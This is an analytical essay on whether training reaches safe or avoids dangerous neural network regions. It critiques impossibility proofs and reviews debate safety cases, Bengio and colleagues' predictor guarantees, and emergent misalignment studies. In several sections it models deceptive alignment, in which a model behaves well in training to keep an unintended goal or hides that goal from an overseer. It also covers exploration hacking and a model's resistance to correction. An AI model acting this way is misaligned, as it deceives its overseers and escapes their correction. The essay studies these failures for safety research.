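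Another theorem in the preprint is meant to extend results about perfect safety to every positive error tolerance. Its proof assumes that the settings with an error of at most ε are a subset of those that meet a stricter limit δ. This is backwards, since a setting with an error of 0.5% meets a limit of 1% but not one of 0.1%. For example, if a model has a single weight θ and its error is |θ|, only θ = 0 is perfectly safe, but the settings within a tolerance of 0.01 form an interval of length 0.02.

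Even a correct proof that a set has measure zero would not show that the set is thin. A plane in three-dimensional space has measure zero, but its codimension is only 1, and paths cross it easily.

Whether the safe set is thin depends on how we define safety. Requiring an output to equal an exact number usually removes one dimension from the set, while requiring it to stay below a limit removes none. A language model that samples its responses gives every response some probability, so if perfect safety means that no harmful response is possible, the safe set is empty. Models can then only meet a standard that allows a small positive probability of harm, and the settings that keep the probability strictly below that limit have volume.

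### Thin sets that attract

If the safe set is thin, the avoidance axiom already contains nearly all of the theorem's conclusion. The only thing left to prove is that training doesn't start in the safe set.

We can prove the avoidance axiom for gradient flow on a smooth loss. Tracing the thin set backwards along the flow for a time T sweeps out a set with at most one extra dimension. This larger set still has dimension less than n, so the starting points from which the flow reaches the thin set within time T have measure zero.

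But a path can get arbitrarily close to a set without touching it, as in the valley of the two-weight example. In three dimensions, the minima of the loss L = (x² + y²)/2 form the z-axis, a line of codimension 2. Gradient flow multiplies x and y by e^(−t) and leaves z unchanged, so every path converges to the line. By time 6.9, the distance to the line has fallen by a factor of a thousand and the loss by a factor of a million. A path that starts away from the line never touches it, as the axiom requires, but that makes no practical difference when the path gets this close.

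The axiom can fail when training takes finite steps. For example, gradient descent with step size 1 lands exactly on the line after one step from any starting point.

The loss that guides the path also determines where the minima are, so the path is far from generic relative to them. A path that ignored the loss would behave as transversality theory suggests. A straight path in a random direction, starting at distance 1 from the line, has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing within 0.001 of it. If the loss is instead half the sum of ten squares, the minima have codimension 10 and the chance is about 10⁻²⁸. In both cases, gradient flow gets within 0.001 of the minima from every start at distance 1, and needs only 6.9 units of time.

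The low-loss settings of real networks can be thin in the same way. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, considers a network with n weights, one output and d training examples, where n > d. Fitting an example exactly imposes one equation on the weights, and each equation normally removes one dimension. Cooper proves that, with smooth activation functions, the zero-loss set is a smooth surface of dimension n − d if it is not empty. This may require an arbitrarily small change to the desired outputs.

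For example, a network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, one output and bias terms has 78,601 weights. If it is trained on 50 images, its zero-loss set has dimension 78,551, and so codimension 50. Cooper proves that this set is not empty if the activation is a smoothed ReLU, because the hidden layer has more neurons than there are images. In practice, networks of this size routinely fit such small datasets almost perfectly, whereas the reasoning of *The Alignment Trap* implies that training would never fit these 50 images.

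Cooper also shows that, where the 50 surfaces cross cleanly, the loss curves upwards in 50 independent directions and is flat to second order in the rest. The set therefore resembles the z-axis in the three-dimensional example, and gradient flow converges to it from any starting point close enough. This doesn't show that gradient flow from a random start will get that close. One sufficient condition uses the tangent kernel K from the section on architecture. If the smallest eigenvalue of K on the training inputs stays above some κ > 0, the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt).

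*The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) extends the count to networks with several outputs, where each example removes one dimension per output. Neither result covers a network with more constraints than weights, such as a language model trained on more words than it has weights. Such a network may have no zero-loss setting.

Transversality theory does apply when we choose the path's directions independently of the loss. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) describes methods that train a network only within a randomly chosen low-dimensional slice of parameter space. A random slice with 40 dimensions typically misses a set of codimension 50, so training within the slice could not fit the 50 images exactly.

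A few months after *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) shifted the argument in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* from the rarity of safe parameter settings to the density of failures among a network's inputs. For ReLU networks, Yao counts an input as unstable if it lies near a boundary where a neuron switches on or off. But the output only changes slope there and does not jump, so being near a boundary is not itself a failure. In one worked example, the largest safe network has about 0.00003 parameters, so even a network with one weight would count as unsafe. Yao also concedes that training is biased towards "locally stable regions" of parameter space, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier argument's use of generic training paths.

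### Rarity among functions

*The Alignment Trap* also measures rarity by counting functions. On m input bits there are 2^(2^m) yes-or-no functions. If exactly one is safe, the safe fraction is 2^(−2^m), or about one in four billion for five bits. This fraction depends on assuming that only one function is safe. If either answer is safe on half of the 32 possible inputs, and only one answer is safe on each of the rest, 65,536 functions are safe.

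More importantly, the correct function for any fully specified task is just as rare by the same count. The parity of three particular bits out of 100 is one of 2^(2^100) Boolean functions of 100 bits, yet SGD can learn it. Training would almost certainly miss such a rare function if it picked functions uniformly at random, but the loss favours some functions over others.

Another theorem in the preprint covers learners whose final weights have a smooth probability distribution. Such a learner has zero probability of landing exactly on a safe set of measure zero, so if every policy outside the set has a risk of at least ε_min, the learner's average risk is also at least ε_min. But if risk varies continuously with the weights, as the preprint assumes elsewhere, weights just outside the safe set have risks arbitrarily close to zero. The largest valid ε_min is then zero, so the theorem doesn't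 rule out any level of average risk.

### When rarity does matter

Suppose the loss is again (x² + y²)/2, and a setting is safe only if it is near the z-axis with z between −0.01 and 0.01. The loss does not depend on z, so gradient flow never changes z. If z starts evenly spread between −1 and 1, 1% of runs end up safe, however long they last. If safety required z to be exactly zero, almost no run would end up safe.

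Part of Yao's argument still holds. If the training objective carries no information about safety, nothing pulls the path towards the safe set. The chance of ending there then depends on how much of the low-loss region is safe and how training runs are distributed across it.

Even a weak penalty on z changes the outcome. If we add 0.01·z²/2 to the loss, z shrinks as e^(−0.01t), and every run gets z into the safe range by time 461. But at time 6.9, when x and y have shrunk a thousandfold, z has fallen by only 7%, so a developer who stopped training then would have a capable model that is probably still unsafe.

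Sometimes the model has no access to the missing information. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that no objective defined on inputs and outputs can make an agent's actions safe if the input omits the user's intent and the authority the user has granted. Suppose an agent receives the same request to delete an account from people who may delete it and from people who may not. If nothing in the input separates the two groups, a policy that always deletes will obey people who lack permission, and one that always refuses will turn away people who have it. This limit applies to every policy that uses only this input, so a better optimiser or a longer run would not help. The developer has to give the agent more information or check permissions outside the model.

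### Do capability and safety pull in opposite directions?

*The Alignment Trap* separately claims that the gradients for capability and safety oppose each other, and supports this with only a proof sketch. Let C be a loss that measures lack of capability and S a loss that measures lack of safety. Under gradient flow on C alone, S changes at the rate

dS/dt = −∇S · ∇C

so capability training makes the model less safe wherever the two gradients point more than 90 degrees apart. In a billion dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost exactly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.00003. Strong opposition therefore needs a specific cause, such as a task that rewards deception.

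Gradient flow can also lower both losses when their gradients partly oppose each other. If the gradients have equal length and are 120 degrees apart, gradient flow on C + S lowers each loss at half the speed that training on it alone would. Every small step that improves one loss worsens the other to first order only when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions. A developer can measure the angle at points along a run, but a general theorem would have to show that it stays near 180 degrees for every relevant task and model.

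Related experiments suggest that the effect of earlier safety training depends on the environment. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used GRPO to train two base models, each with seven billion weights, in an environment where a model could exploit users harmfully. One was from the Llama 2 family and the other from Qwen1.5. Both learned to exploit users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models of the same size, which had already had safety training, showed little or no harmful exploitation, probably because they rarely tried it and training therefore had little to reinforce. In other environments, earlier safety training could have the opposite effect. These experiments did not measure gradients, but they are evidence against the idea that further training on a reward always erodes safety.

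### A claim that training does reach a safe region

Anyone arguing that training will find a safe policy has to identify what drives training toward one and show that this influence is strong enough. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what such an argument would need. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results.

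The developer trains the agent through a debate between two models, a prover and an estimator. The prover supports an answer with a set of smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each claim a probability. The rewards depend on verdicts from a model that simulates human judges. The rules are meant to make honesty the best strategy for both debaters.

The reach claim is that training arrives at an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain more than a little by switching to any other policy. The safety case then needs a proof that the agent errs in at most a small fraction of cases at every such equilibrium. It also assumes a setting where a few errors cannot cause a disaster. Because the equilibrium only has to be approximate, the target region can have volume in parameter space, so thinness would not prevent training from reaching it.

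Convergence is harder to establish than in ordinary training because the two debaters do not descend a single loss. Suppose one player controls x and tries to raise the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to lower it. The flow is

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −x

The equilibrium is (0, 0), but the flow circles it forever at a constant distance. Gradient steps of size 0.1 spiral outwards, and after 1,000 steps the players are about 145 times as far from the equilibrium as at the start. Real debates have different rewards, so this may not happen there, but rewarding good play is not enough to guarantee convergence.

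Buhl and colleagues divide the reach claim into three parts. First, a proof would have to show that models with realistic amounts of computation can play an approximate equilibrium. The developer would then look for signs that training has settled into a local equilibrium, such as diminishing returns and reasonable outputs, and finally would have to show that this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

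There is little evidence for this last part. Buhl and colleagues cite a result that an equilibrium is easy to compute in games where one player moves first and the strategies fit in a table, but they note that debate between neural networks is not such a game. They also acknowledge that SGD might get stuck in a local minimum and that they have no good evidence against this. Diminishing returns don't rule out a local minimum, because in the two-action example from the previous section, 90% of the sampled runs had completely flat rewards as a result of never trying the better action.

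They expect the main obstacle to be exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids rewarded behaviour (see the previous section). The safety case therefore needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not passing up substantial rewards. They don't know how to get this evidence and call this "a major gap".

One proposed test is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward falls sharply, the pair was not at equilibrium. If it stays the same, the prover may be playing well, or the estimator may not have explored strategies that exploit the prover's weaknesses. Another test is to sample many times from a trusted model and measure the reward of the best sample. As with pass@k, the samples can easily miss a rare strategy. Both tests can find missed reward, but they give only a lower bound on it, and the equilibrium claim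 needs an upper bound.

Other proposals aim to predict missed rewards without finding the strategies that earn them. A developer could train a separate model to forecast the returns to further exploration, or use the debaters' internal structure to tell whether training stopped because it reached an equilibrium or because it explored poorly. The developer could also use the structure of the weights to identify new training data that would have an unusually large effect on the reward. Researchers could test all these methods on models deliberately trained to hold back, since they would already know the right answer.

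To close the gap, a developer would need a method from this list that reliably bounds the missed reward, even when a model is trying to hide it. They would also need theory or experiments showing that SGD reaches an approximate equilibrium of the debate game within a realistic training budget. Buhl and colleagues hope better debate rules will make the equilibrium easier to find, and they list as an open empirical question whether training reliably reaches it. More exploration makes the agent safer only if the rewards are sound, because a thorough search under faulty rewards can find better ways to deceive the judge.

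## What would it take to show that training avoids dangerous models?

A developer could try to show that training almost never produces a dangerous model, instead of showing that it reaches a safe one. Bengio and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind. It requires dangerous models to be rare at the start of training among models with the same loss, though they need not have measure zero. It also requires a limit on how much training can increase their frequency. The proof takes only a few lines, so nearly all the difficulty is in establishing these two conditions.

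### Which predictors count as dangerous

The theorem concerns a predictor, a network that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Developers train it on a fixed dataset, with a loss that is lowest when every answer equals the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the data and a chosen prior. For most text, the dataset records only that someone wrote it, so that the network learns to explain what people write rather than imitate them. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, describes the aim as honest prediction without goals.

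In deployment, a guardrail checks each of the predictor's answers. The predictor estimates how much releasing the answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm. If the increase reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer.

A predictor is dangerous if its whole deployment, even behind the guardrail, raises the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is ln 2 (about 0.69) and the harm has a probability of one in a million when the system withholds every answer. A predictor is then dangerous if deploying it raises that probability above about two in a million. These probabilities are judged by the posterior, so the theorem does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. It also does not cover deliberate misuse.

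### The theorem

Sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their loss. Let R_shell be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under the random distribution from which training starts. Let C_bad be a cap on enrichment: at every training step, the dangerous fraction of each band is at most C_bad times what it was at the start. Then, at every step,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

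This follows because the probability of a dangerous predictor is the average of the bands' dangerous fractions, weighted by the probability that a run is in each band. Each fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average is too. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band at the start, and training enriches no band more than 50 times, the probability of a dangerous predictor never exceeds one in 20,000. Bengio and colleagues call the theorem "algebraic" once the cap is assumed.

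The bands prevent a misleading count. Suppose one in a trillion random networks is dangerous, but one in a hundred random networks with low loss is. The first figure would understate the risk, because training moves runs to low loss, where the second applies. In this case, R_shell is at least one in a hundred.

The theorem also assumes absolute continuity, which means that any set of predictors with probability zero at the start keeps probability zero throughout training. Without this assumption, a dangerous set could start with probability zero and later have positive probability, which no multiple of its starting probability could bound. Gradient flow on a smooth loss satisfies the assumption at any finite time if the starting weights have positive density everywhere. This follows from tracing the flow backward, as in the argument that almost every start avoids saddles. Training with finite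 steps can violate the assumption, as when gradient descent with step size 1 landed exactly on a line of minima in the previous section.

The formal requirement asks only that C_bad be finite. The bound is useful only if C_bad is also far smaller than 1/R_shell.

### Training that ignores the consequences of its answers

Bengio and colleagues' argument for a small C_bad requires consequence-invariant training, which means that the loss, the update rule and the choice of which version to keep must not favour a predictor because of the effects its answers would have after release. Training can still teach the predictor to forecast those effects. This requirement rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out keeping whichever version forecast best after release, since a forecast can come true because people acted on it.

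The formal definition of invariance uses a symmetry between two futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. Training is invariant if swapping these futures in every question before an update has the same effect as swapping them after it. In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right each turn, and the released forecast can set the chance of a right step anywhere between 25% and 75%. A predictor that steers the number towards +5 pushes it right at both −3 and 3. The mirror image of this predictor steers towards −5, so a predictor that the swap leaves unchanged cannot steer towards either number.

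Partly trained predictors will rarely be this symmetric, so the requirement applies to training instead. If the starting distribution is also symmetric, training produces the two kinds of steering equally often, so neither can have a probability above one half. With K interchangeable targets, the limit for each is 1/K. The symmetry does not prevent steering towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many interchangeable counterparts an outcome has, but do not analyse that number. It may be small for the harms that matter most, because a future in which an AI system escapes human control is not interchangeable with one in which it doesn't.

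They also argue that a loss automatically meets the requirement if it weights interchangeable questions equally. For a neural network, equal weighting makes the loss symmetric, but the training may still not be. Suppose the two outputs in the architecture section are forecasts of two interchangeable events. Swapping them leaves the loss unchanged, but gradient flow learns one 1,000 times faster because of the tangent kernel. Symmetric training would also require an architecture with the same symmetry.

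### How gradient flow moves probability

Gradient flow provides a direct test of the cap. If the starting weights are random, the probability that the weights are in a region at time t equals the probability that they started at a point the flow takes to that region at time t.

Along a path, the probability density changes by the factor

exp(∫ ΔL dt)

where ΔL, the Laplacian of the loss, is the sum of the curvatures in all coordinate directions. For the one-weight loss 5x², the Laplacian is 10, so the density grows as e^(10t) while the flow squeezes every interval by e^(−10t). The density at a narrow minimum can become enormous even if few runs end there, so the share of runs that end at a minimum depends on its basin of attraction.

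At the start of training, a minimum's share of a low-loss band depends on the width of the well around it. A narrow well with a large basin can therefore make up a small share of its band at the start and a large one after training.

Suppose 100 independent coordinates each start at a random point between 0 and 10. The loss applies the same curve to each coordinate and sums the results. The curve has a ridge at 1, with a narrow safe well to its left and a dangerous well of the same shape and depth to its right. In each coordinate, 90% of starts flow into the dangerous well. A predictor is dangerous only if all 100 coordinates are inside their dangerous wells.

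At the start, each dangerous setting has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 equally likely counterparts with the same loss, in which at least one coordinate sits at the matching point of its safe well. R_shell is therefore 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. After the flow has run long enough, the dangerous fraction is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. This is still small, but it is about 3 × 10²⁵ times the starting fraction, so C_bad must be at least that large.

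The two wells have the same loss, so the shape of the basins produced this enrichment without any training signal about danger. Differences in curvature can have the same effect. If each well attracts half the starts, but the dangerous one is four times narrower, training raises the dangerous share per coordinate from 0.2 to 0.5. Over 100 coordinates, the enrichment is about 6 × 10³⁹. Minibatch noise can add more, because it can attract SGD to sets that gradient flow leaves.

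A tiny R_shell therefore isn't enough to show that training avoids dangerous models. If the dangerous side attracted 99% of starts in each coordinate instead of 90%, R_shell would stay at 0.5¹⁰⁰, but 37% of runs would end up dangerous. The theorem helps only if the rarity of dangerous predictors outweighs their enrichment.

### Why Bengio and colleagues expect rarity to win

In a talk, Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that predictors with goals of their own fill an exponentially small volume of the space of predictors, so they are unlikely to arise by accident. Appendix B of the 2026 paper adds enrichment to this argument. It bounds the dangerous fraction of a band by

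exp(K + I + ln N − dΨ)

K measures how well dangerous predictors can be identified from the properties that training responds to, such as gradients and curvature. I measures how far the starting distribution favours them, and N is the number of distinct patterns of error that would cause the harm. The last term, dΨ, measures rarity, where d is roughly the number of questions the predictor can answer and Ψ is the rarity per question.

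Suppose the harm requires m independent errors, such as the guardrail wrongly judging an answer safe on m separate occasions. Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to grow in proportion to m. Because d is vastly larger than m, they expect rarity to outweigh this growth. They assume that training distinguishes predictors within a band only through the listed properties, and that these properties match dangerousness only by accident.

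The example with 100 coordinates fits their estimate of K, because the logarithm of the enrichment is about 59 and is proportional to the number of coordinates. It also shows why chance alone is not much of a threat, since large enrichment needs a common cause that favours danger in most coordinates at once. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each coordinate, whether the dangerous or the safe well attracts 90% of starts. Averaged over all the tosses, the final dangerous fraction is exactly 0.5¹⁰⁰, the same as at the start, and the probability of an enrichment of 10¹⁰ or more is at most 10⁻¹⁰. In a typical case, 50 coordinates favour each side, and the dangerous fraction falls far below its starting value, to about 5 × 10⁻⁵³.

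The estimate of rarity is less secure. The appendix considers a simple case where the total squared error is fixed and its direction is random. Harm requires m particular questions to receive at least a given share of the error. If m is 100, d is 10,000 and the required share is 10%, the chance of harm is at most e^(−722). If d rises to ten million with the same required share, the bound falls to about e^(−4,000,000), as the argument requires.

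But a guardrail fails when particular errors are large enough, whatever share of the total they make up. With ten million questions, 100 of them account for 0.001% of the total error on average. If harm requires ten times that, the exponent stays at about 701 however many more questions we add. If it requires only twice the average, the exponent is about 19, and an enrichment of e^59 would leave no guarantee. Rarity then grows with m, as K does, so the outcome depends on their relative sizes. The argument is strongest at low loss, where average errors are small and a harmful error has to be many times larger.

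Shared weights can also cause many errors at once. Bengio and colleagues illustrate rarity with a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. Gradual harm to 100 users might require 100 misjudged replies for each. If each error had a 1% probability, independently of the others, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that the theorem does not assume independence. If a single weight made the predictor too lenient on every question about harm, the probability could be 1% instead. In an appendix, they warn that the rarity term can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions that hardly change the loss.

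Because R_shell is the largest fraction in any band, networks that have barely been trained can also make the bound uninformative. Suppose the chatbot would do harm without supervision. A predictor that answers ½ to everything estimates that releasing a reply never changes the odds of harm, so the guardrail never withholds one. If most networks start this way, R_shell is close to 1. Bengio and colleagues consider a start near ½ favourable because they expect dangerous misjudgements to require a low estimate of harm, but their guardrail compares two estimates, and both can be wrong together. The appendix partly fixes this by weighting each band by the probability that training is in it, so early bands stop affecting the bound once training has left them.

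They also give a simpler result that does not need the cap. If training converges to the posterior, and deploying the posterior behind the guardrail keeps the risk within the allowed bound, then the deployed system is safe in the limit of infinite training time. This is a claim about what training eventually reaches, and it gives no guarantee for a run that stops early.

### A goal as the common cause

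The common cause that most worries AI safety researchers is a goal that the developers did not intend. A model with such a goal might behave well during training so that training doesn't change the goal, then act on it later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Suppose developers want a robot to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B, and it has two episodes in training and three afterwards. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training corrects its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can reach B in all three later episodes.

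Such a model would need to have a goal that extends beyond the next update, understand what training rewards, and expect correction to stop eventually. If all three conditions held, its harmful errors would no longer be independent.

Bengio and colleagues reply that their design penalizes hiding such a goal. The predictor can support its answers with explicit statements. It also assigns probabilities to these statements, and inconsistencies among them raise the loss. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

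Others argue about the path of training instead of counting predictors. Let g measure how far the model's goal is from the intended one, and u how far the model is from understanding what training rewards. If it behaves badly only when both are positive, we can write the loss as L = (ug)²/2, which gives the flow

du/dt = −ug²,  dg/dt = −gu²

As in the two-weight example, the flow conserves the difference of squares, here u² − g². If it starts at u = 1 and g = 0.6, it ends at u = 0.8 and g = 0, so the model acquires the intended goal. If it starts at u = 0.6 and g = 1, it ends at u = 0 and g = 0.8. This model understands what training rewards and behaves perfectly, but its goal is still wrong. Whichever quantity starts smaller reaches zero, and the loss then has no slope that would change the other.

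This argument assumes that goals and understanding can change separately, and that the slope on the goal is zero once behaviour is good. The main objection is that a deceptive model uses computation to keep checking whether it can safely misbehave, which leaves less for the task, so an honest model should still have a lower loss. But the difference may be tiny on hard tasks. If deception adds only 0.001·g²/2 to the loss, g takes 693 units of time to halve once u is zero. Deception could also have an offsetting advantage, because the model can read in its input about what its developers want instead of storing it all in its weights.

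### Does the order of learning matter?

In this example the final goal depends on the starting point, which makes training path-dependent. We might also expect simple, imperfect goals to appear first, because a goal that tracks what developers want may need several components that are useful only together. A local search is unlikely to build one of these components before the others exist. The same problem arises near the saddle in the two-weight example.

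The order in which honest and deceptive models appear matters much less if the result of training doesn't depend on the path it took. In the Bayesian model that Elliott and colleagues use, for example, the preferred region depends on regret and complexity, regardless of where learning began. Someone who believes that training behaves like this should compare the final volumes of honest and deceptive models and ignore which appeared first.

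The honest and deceptive endpoints above both have a loss of zero, so two runs can have equal scores but different goals. Critics of path-dependent arguments can point to cases where different random starts give models with similar scores, but these cases don't show that the runs reached the same goal. Checking that would require comparing how the models behave on inputs outside the training data.

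### A training signal against deception

Developers could instead add a term to the loss that is meant to push the model away from deception throughout training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares two ways to use an overseer, a human assisted by a model. In the first, the overseer inspects the model being trained at intervals, but that model might become deceptive between inspections and then hide it. In the second, the overseer's estimate of catastrophic behaviour is part of the loss at every step, which Hubinger hopes would provide "a consistent gradient away from deception".

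In the example, this means adding λg²/2 to the loss. Then g shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt) from every starting point, and it keeps shrinking even after the model behaves perfectly. The argument assumes that the overseer's signal depends on the goal itself.

Hubinger himself raises the main objection, that training may produce models that pass the inspection without having the property it is meant to check. Suppose h measures how visible the goal is to the overseer, and the added term becomes λ(gh)²/2. The flow can then reduce the penalty by hiding the goal. If g = 0.8 and h = 0.5 once u has reached zero, the run ends at g ≈ 0.62 and h = 0. The overseer then reports no problem, although most of the unintended goal remains.

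Hubinger proposes having the overseer enforce a simpler property that rules out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, without regard to the output's consequences. If the overseer can reliably verify that a model is myopic, hiding the goal no longer lowers the penalty. But no one can guarantee such a check without good tools for inspecting networks, and Hubinger expects the result to depend heavily on those tools. He also warns that rewarding a model for human approval could counteract the overseer's signal, because the model can also earn approval by fooling the human.

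### Can SGD replace one goal with another?

Some researchers are less worried about an early unintended goal because they expect further training to replace it. If the goal still causes mistakes, the loss has a slope that could change it. This requires a downhill path in the loss from the unintended goal to its replacement.

A mixture of two goals might perform worse than either one, which would put a barrier between them. A path of constant low loss around the barrier would not be enough to move gradient flow from one goal to the other, because the loss has no slope along such a path. This weakens the reply that a network has many ways around a barrier, which optimists can support with the experiments that connect low-loss settings with simple curves. In the example, the points with u = 0 and g between 0 and 0.8 all have zero loss and connect the deceptive endpoint to the intended goal,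 but gradient flow that reaches any of these points stays there.

Label noise would move SGD along this path towards g = 0, by the drift described in the section on minibatch noise, but only because we put the intended goal at the flattest minimum. If the unintended goal were flatter, the same noise would move SGD towards it instead. Even where the loss has a slope, training can stop at the first goal that produces good enough behaviour, which could be another unintended goal that leads the model to behave well for strategic reasons.

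### A basin around corrigibility

A corrigible model lets its developers correct it, or even helps them do so. Some researchers argue that developers need only get close to corrigibility, because a mostly corrigible model would help to remove its remaining faults. If they are right, corrigible models would have a basin of attraction around them.

This process is not gradient flow on a fixed loss, because the developers change the training in response to what they learn. We can still write a simple equation for it. Let c, between 0 and 1, measure the model's resistance to correction. Suppose corrections reduce c at the rate c(1 − c), since a more resistant model has more to correct but cooperates less, while other training pressures raise c at a constant rate p:

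dc/dt = p − c(1 − c)

If p = 0.09, every start below 0.9 moves to 0.1, and every start above 0.9 moves towards full resistance. The basin around 0.1 is wide, but 0.1 is not perfect corrigibility.

The argument depends on Nagumo's condition holding along the whole edge of the basin. Developers cannot confirm this with spot checks, because corrections that work for known faults may fail for others. A deceptive model also accepts correction while it predicts that its developers will keep checking, so good behaviour does not show that a model is inside the basin.

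Defenders reply that a corrigible model would tell its developers about faults they could not find, so they would not have to check the basin's whole edge themselves. This helps if the model's reports are honest and corrections stay strong enough as its training changes. If p rises above 0.25, perhaps because a new task rewards evading supervision, the basin disappears and resistance grows wherever training starts.

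## How can a claim about a region be tested on real training runs?

The equation for corrigibility in the previous section contains a number, c, for a model's resistance to correction, but nobody knows how to measure c. To test whether training reaches or avoids a region, developers first need a way to tell whether a network is inside it. They can use a behavioural test, a level of the loss or a distance in weight space.

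### What each measurement misses

Behavioural tests come closest to what safety claims are about, but they cover only the inputs that someone tried. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on risky financial advice. The model then gave harmful answers to harmless questions, yet a standard benchmark of harmful requests showed no strong sign of the change. Results also depend on the choice of questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the first study of this effect found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions selected after the fact, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Grading also adds error. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models score the same 100 responses, the scores agreed only moderately.

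The loss is easy to measure, but networks with equal loss can follow different policies, as the state space models that Slutzky and colleagues trained with and without one extra sequence did. A loss level is therefore a good definition only for the region of networks that fit the training data.

Distance in weight space has the opposite fault. In the a·w·x network, the weights (1, 1) and (2, ½) give the same policy even though they are more than one unit apart. A short move in some directions can also change the policy a great deal.

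### How much do repeated runs differ?

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) devised a test of whether two runs end in the same region. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own random order of examples and random alterations to the images. Then they measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two copies' final weights. They counted the copies as linearly connected if the error along the line stayed less than two percentage points above the average error of the endpoints.

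When Frankle and colleagues split the runs at the very start, only their smallest network passed the test. For the others, the error in the middle of the line rose to that of random guessing. ResNet-20, a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10, passed when the split came at least 3% of the way through training. The larger ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs, passed when it came at least about 20% of the way through. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on two networks with full-length training after the split, and the results hardly changed.

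In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed one copy slightly, then removed the random differences between the copies by training both on identical minibatches. At the start of training, a slight change to a single weight of ResNet-20 produced a large barrier between the two final networks. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the initial weights' scale left any barrier.

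Larger batches, a slower warmup of the step size, and a wider, shallower network all made the runs less sensitive, while Adam and weight decay made them more sensitive. Combining the wide network with the slower warmup still did not remove the barriers for changes made at the start. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, although a linear approximation predicts that it would. This fits the earlier finding that gradient descent stays much closer to the flow than the worst-case bound guarantees.

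Two networks can behave the same even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. In the two-weight example, the settings (2, ½) and (½, 2) give the same policy, but the loss halfway between them is 0.158. Kwok and colleagues tested whether neuron order explained the barriers they found, but reordering one copy's neurons to match the other's did not lower them. They also found that the copies' internal representations differed more where the barriers were higher. Linearly connected networks can still disagree on individual examples, so the absence of a barrier does not prove that two networks behave the same. Early training fixes a connected low-loss region, but the policy can still vary within it.

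These results come from small image classifiers and carry over only partly to language models. Fine-tuning usually starts from a pretrained network, which is far less sensitive than a randomly initialized one. But when Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, on two tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. Distance in weight space correlated closely with barrier size in the image classifiers but hardly at all in the fine-tuned language models.

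Whether repeated runs agree also depends on the property being measured. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a language model with 35 billion weights that differed only in the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Two runs scored about 76 and the third 68.7, a gap larger than the effect of any change to the data or method in the study. Yet all three models always reasoned in Greek, as they were trained to. Any one of these runs would have supported the claim that training reaches models that reason in Greek, but one would have contradicted the claim that it reaches a score of at least 75.

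### Emergent misalignment as a region of conduct

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to write code with security flaws without disclosing them. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish for power in answers unrelated to code. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misconduct that results from training on a narrow kind.

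Turner and colleagues (2025) reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour during training, with a matching signature in the weights. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared a general solution, in which the model misbehaves everywhere, with a narrow one, in which it misbehaves only on the subject it was trained on. They found the general solution easier to reach and more stable. If this is right, training favours one of two regions that both fit the data.

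Schreiber and Goldstein tested how reliably models enter the region. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after being betrayed. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned than their copies with both seeds, and three more did with one seed.

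They also tested checkpoints about every five steps during the 40 or so steps of training. Misalignment appeared late. On average, models had learned 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the secure copy. For Qwen3-235B, a model with 235 billion weights, that checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so stopping at step 20 would have worked only with the first seed. A checkpoint without a *significant* difference can still be slightly misaligned, since a small test will miss small changes.

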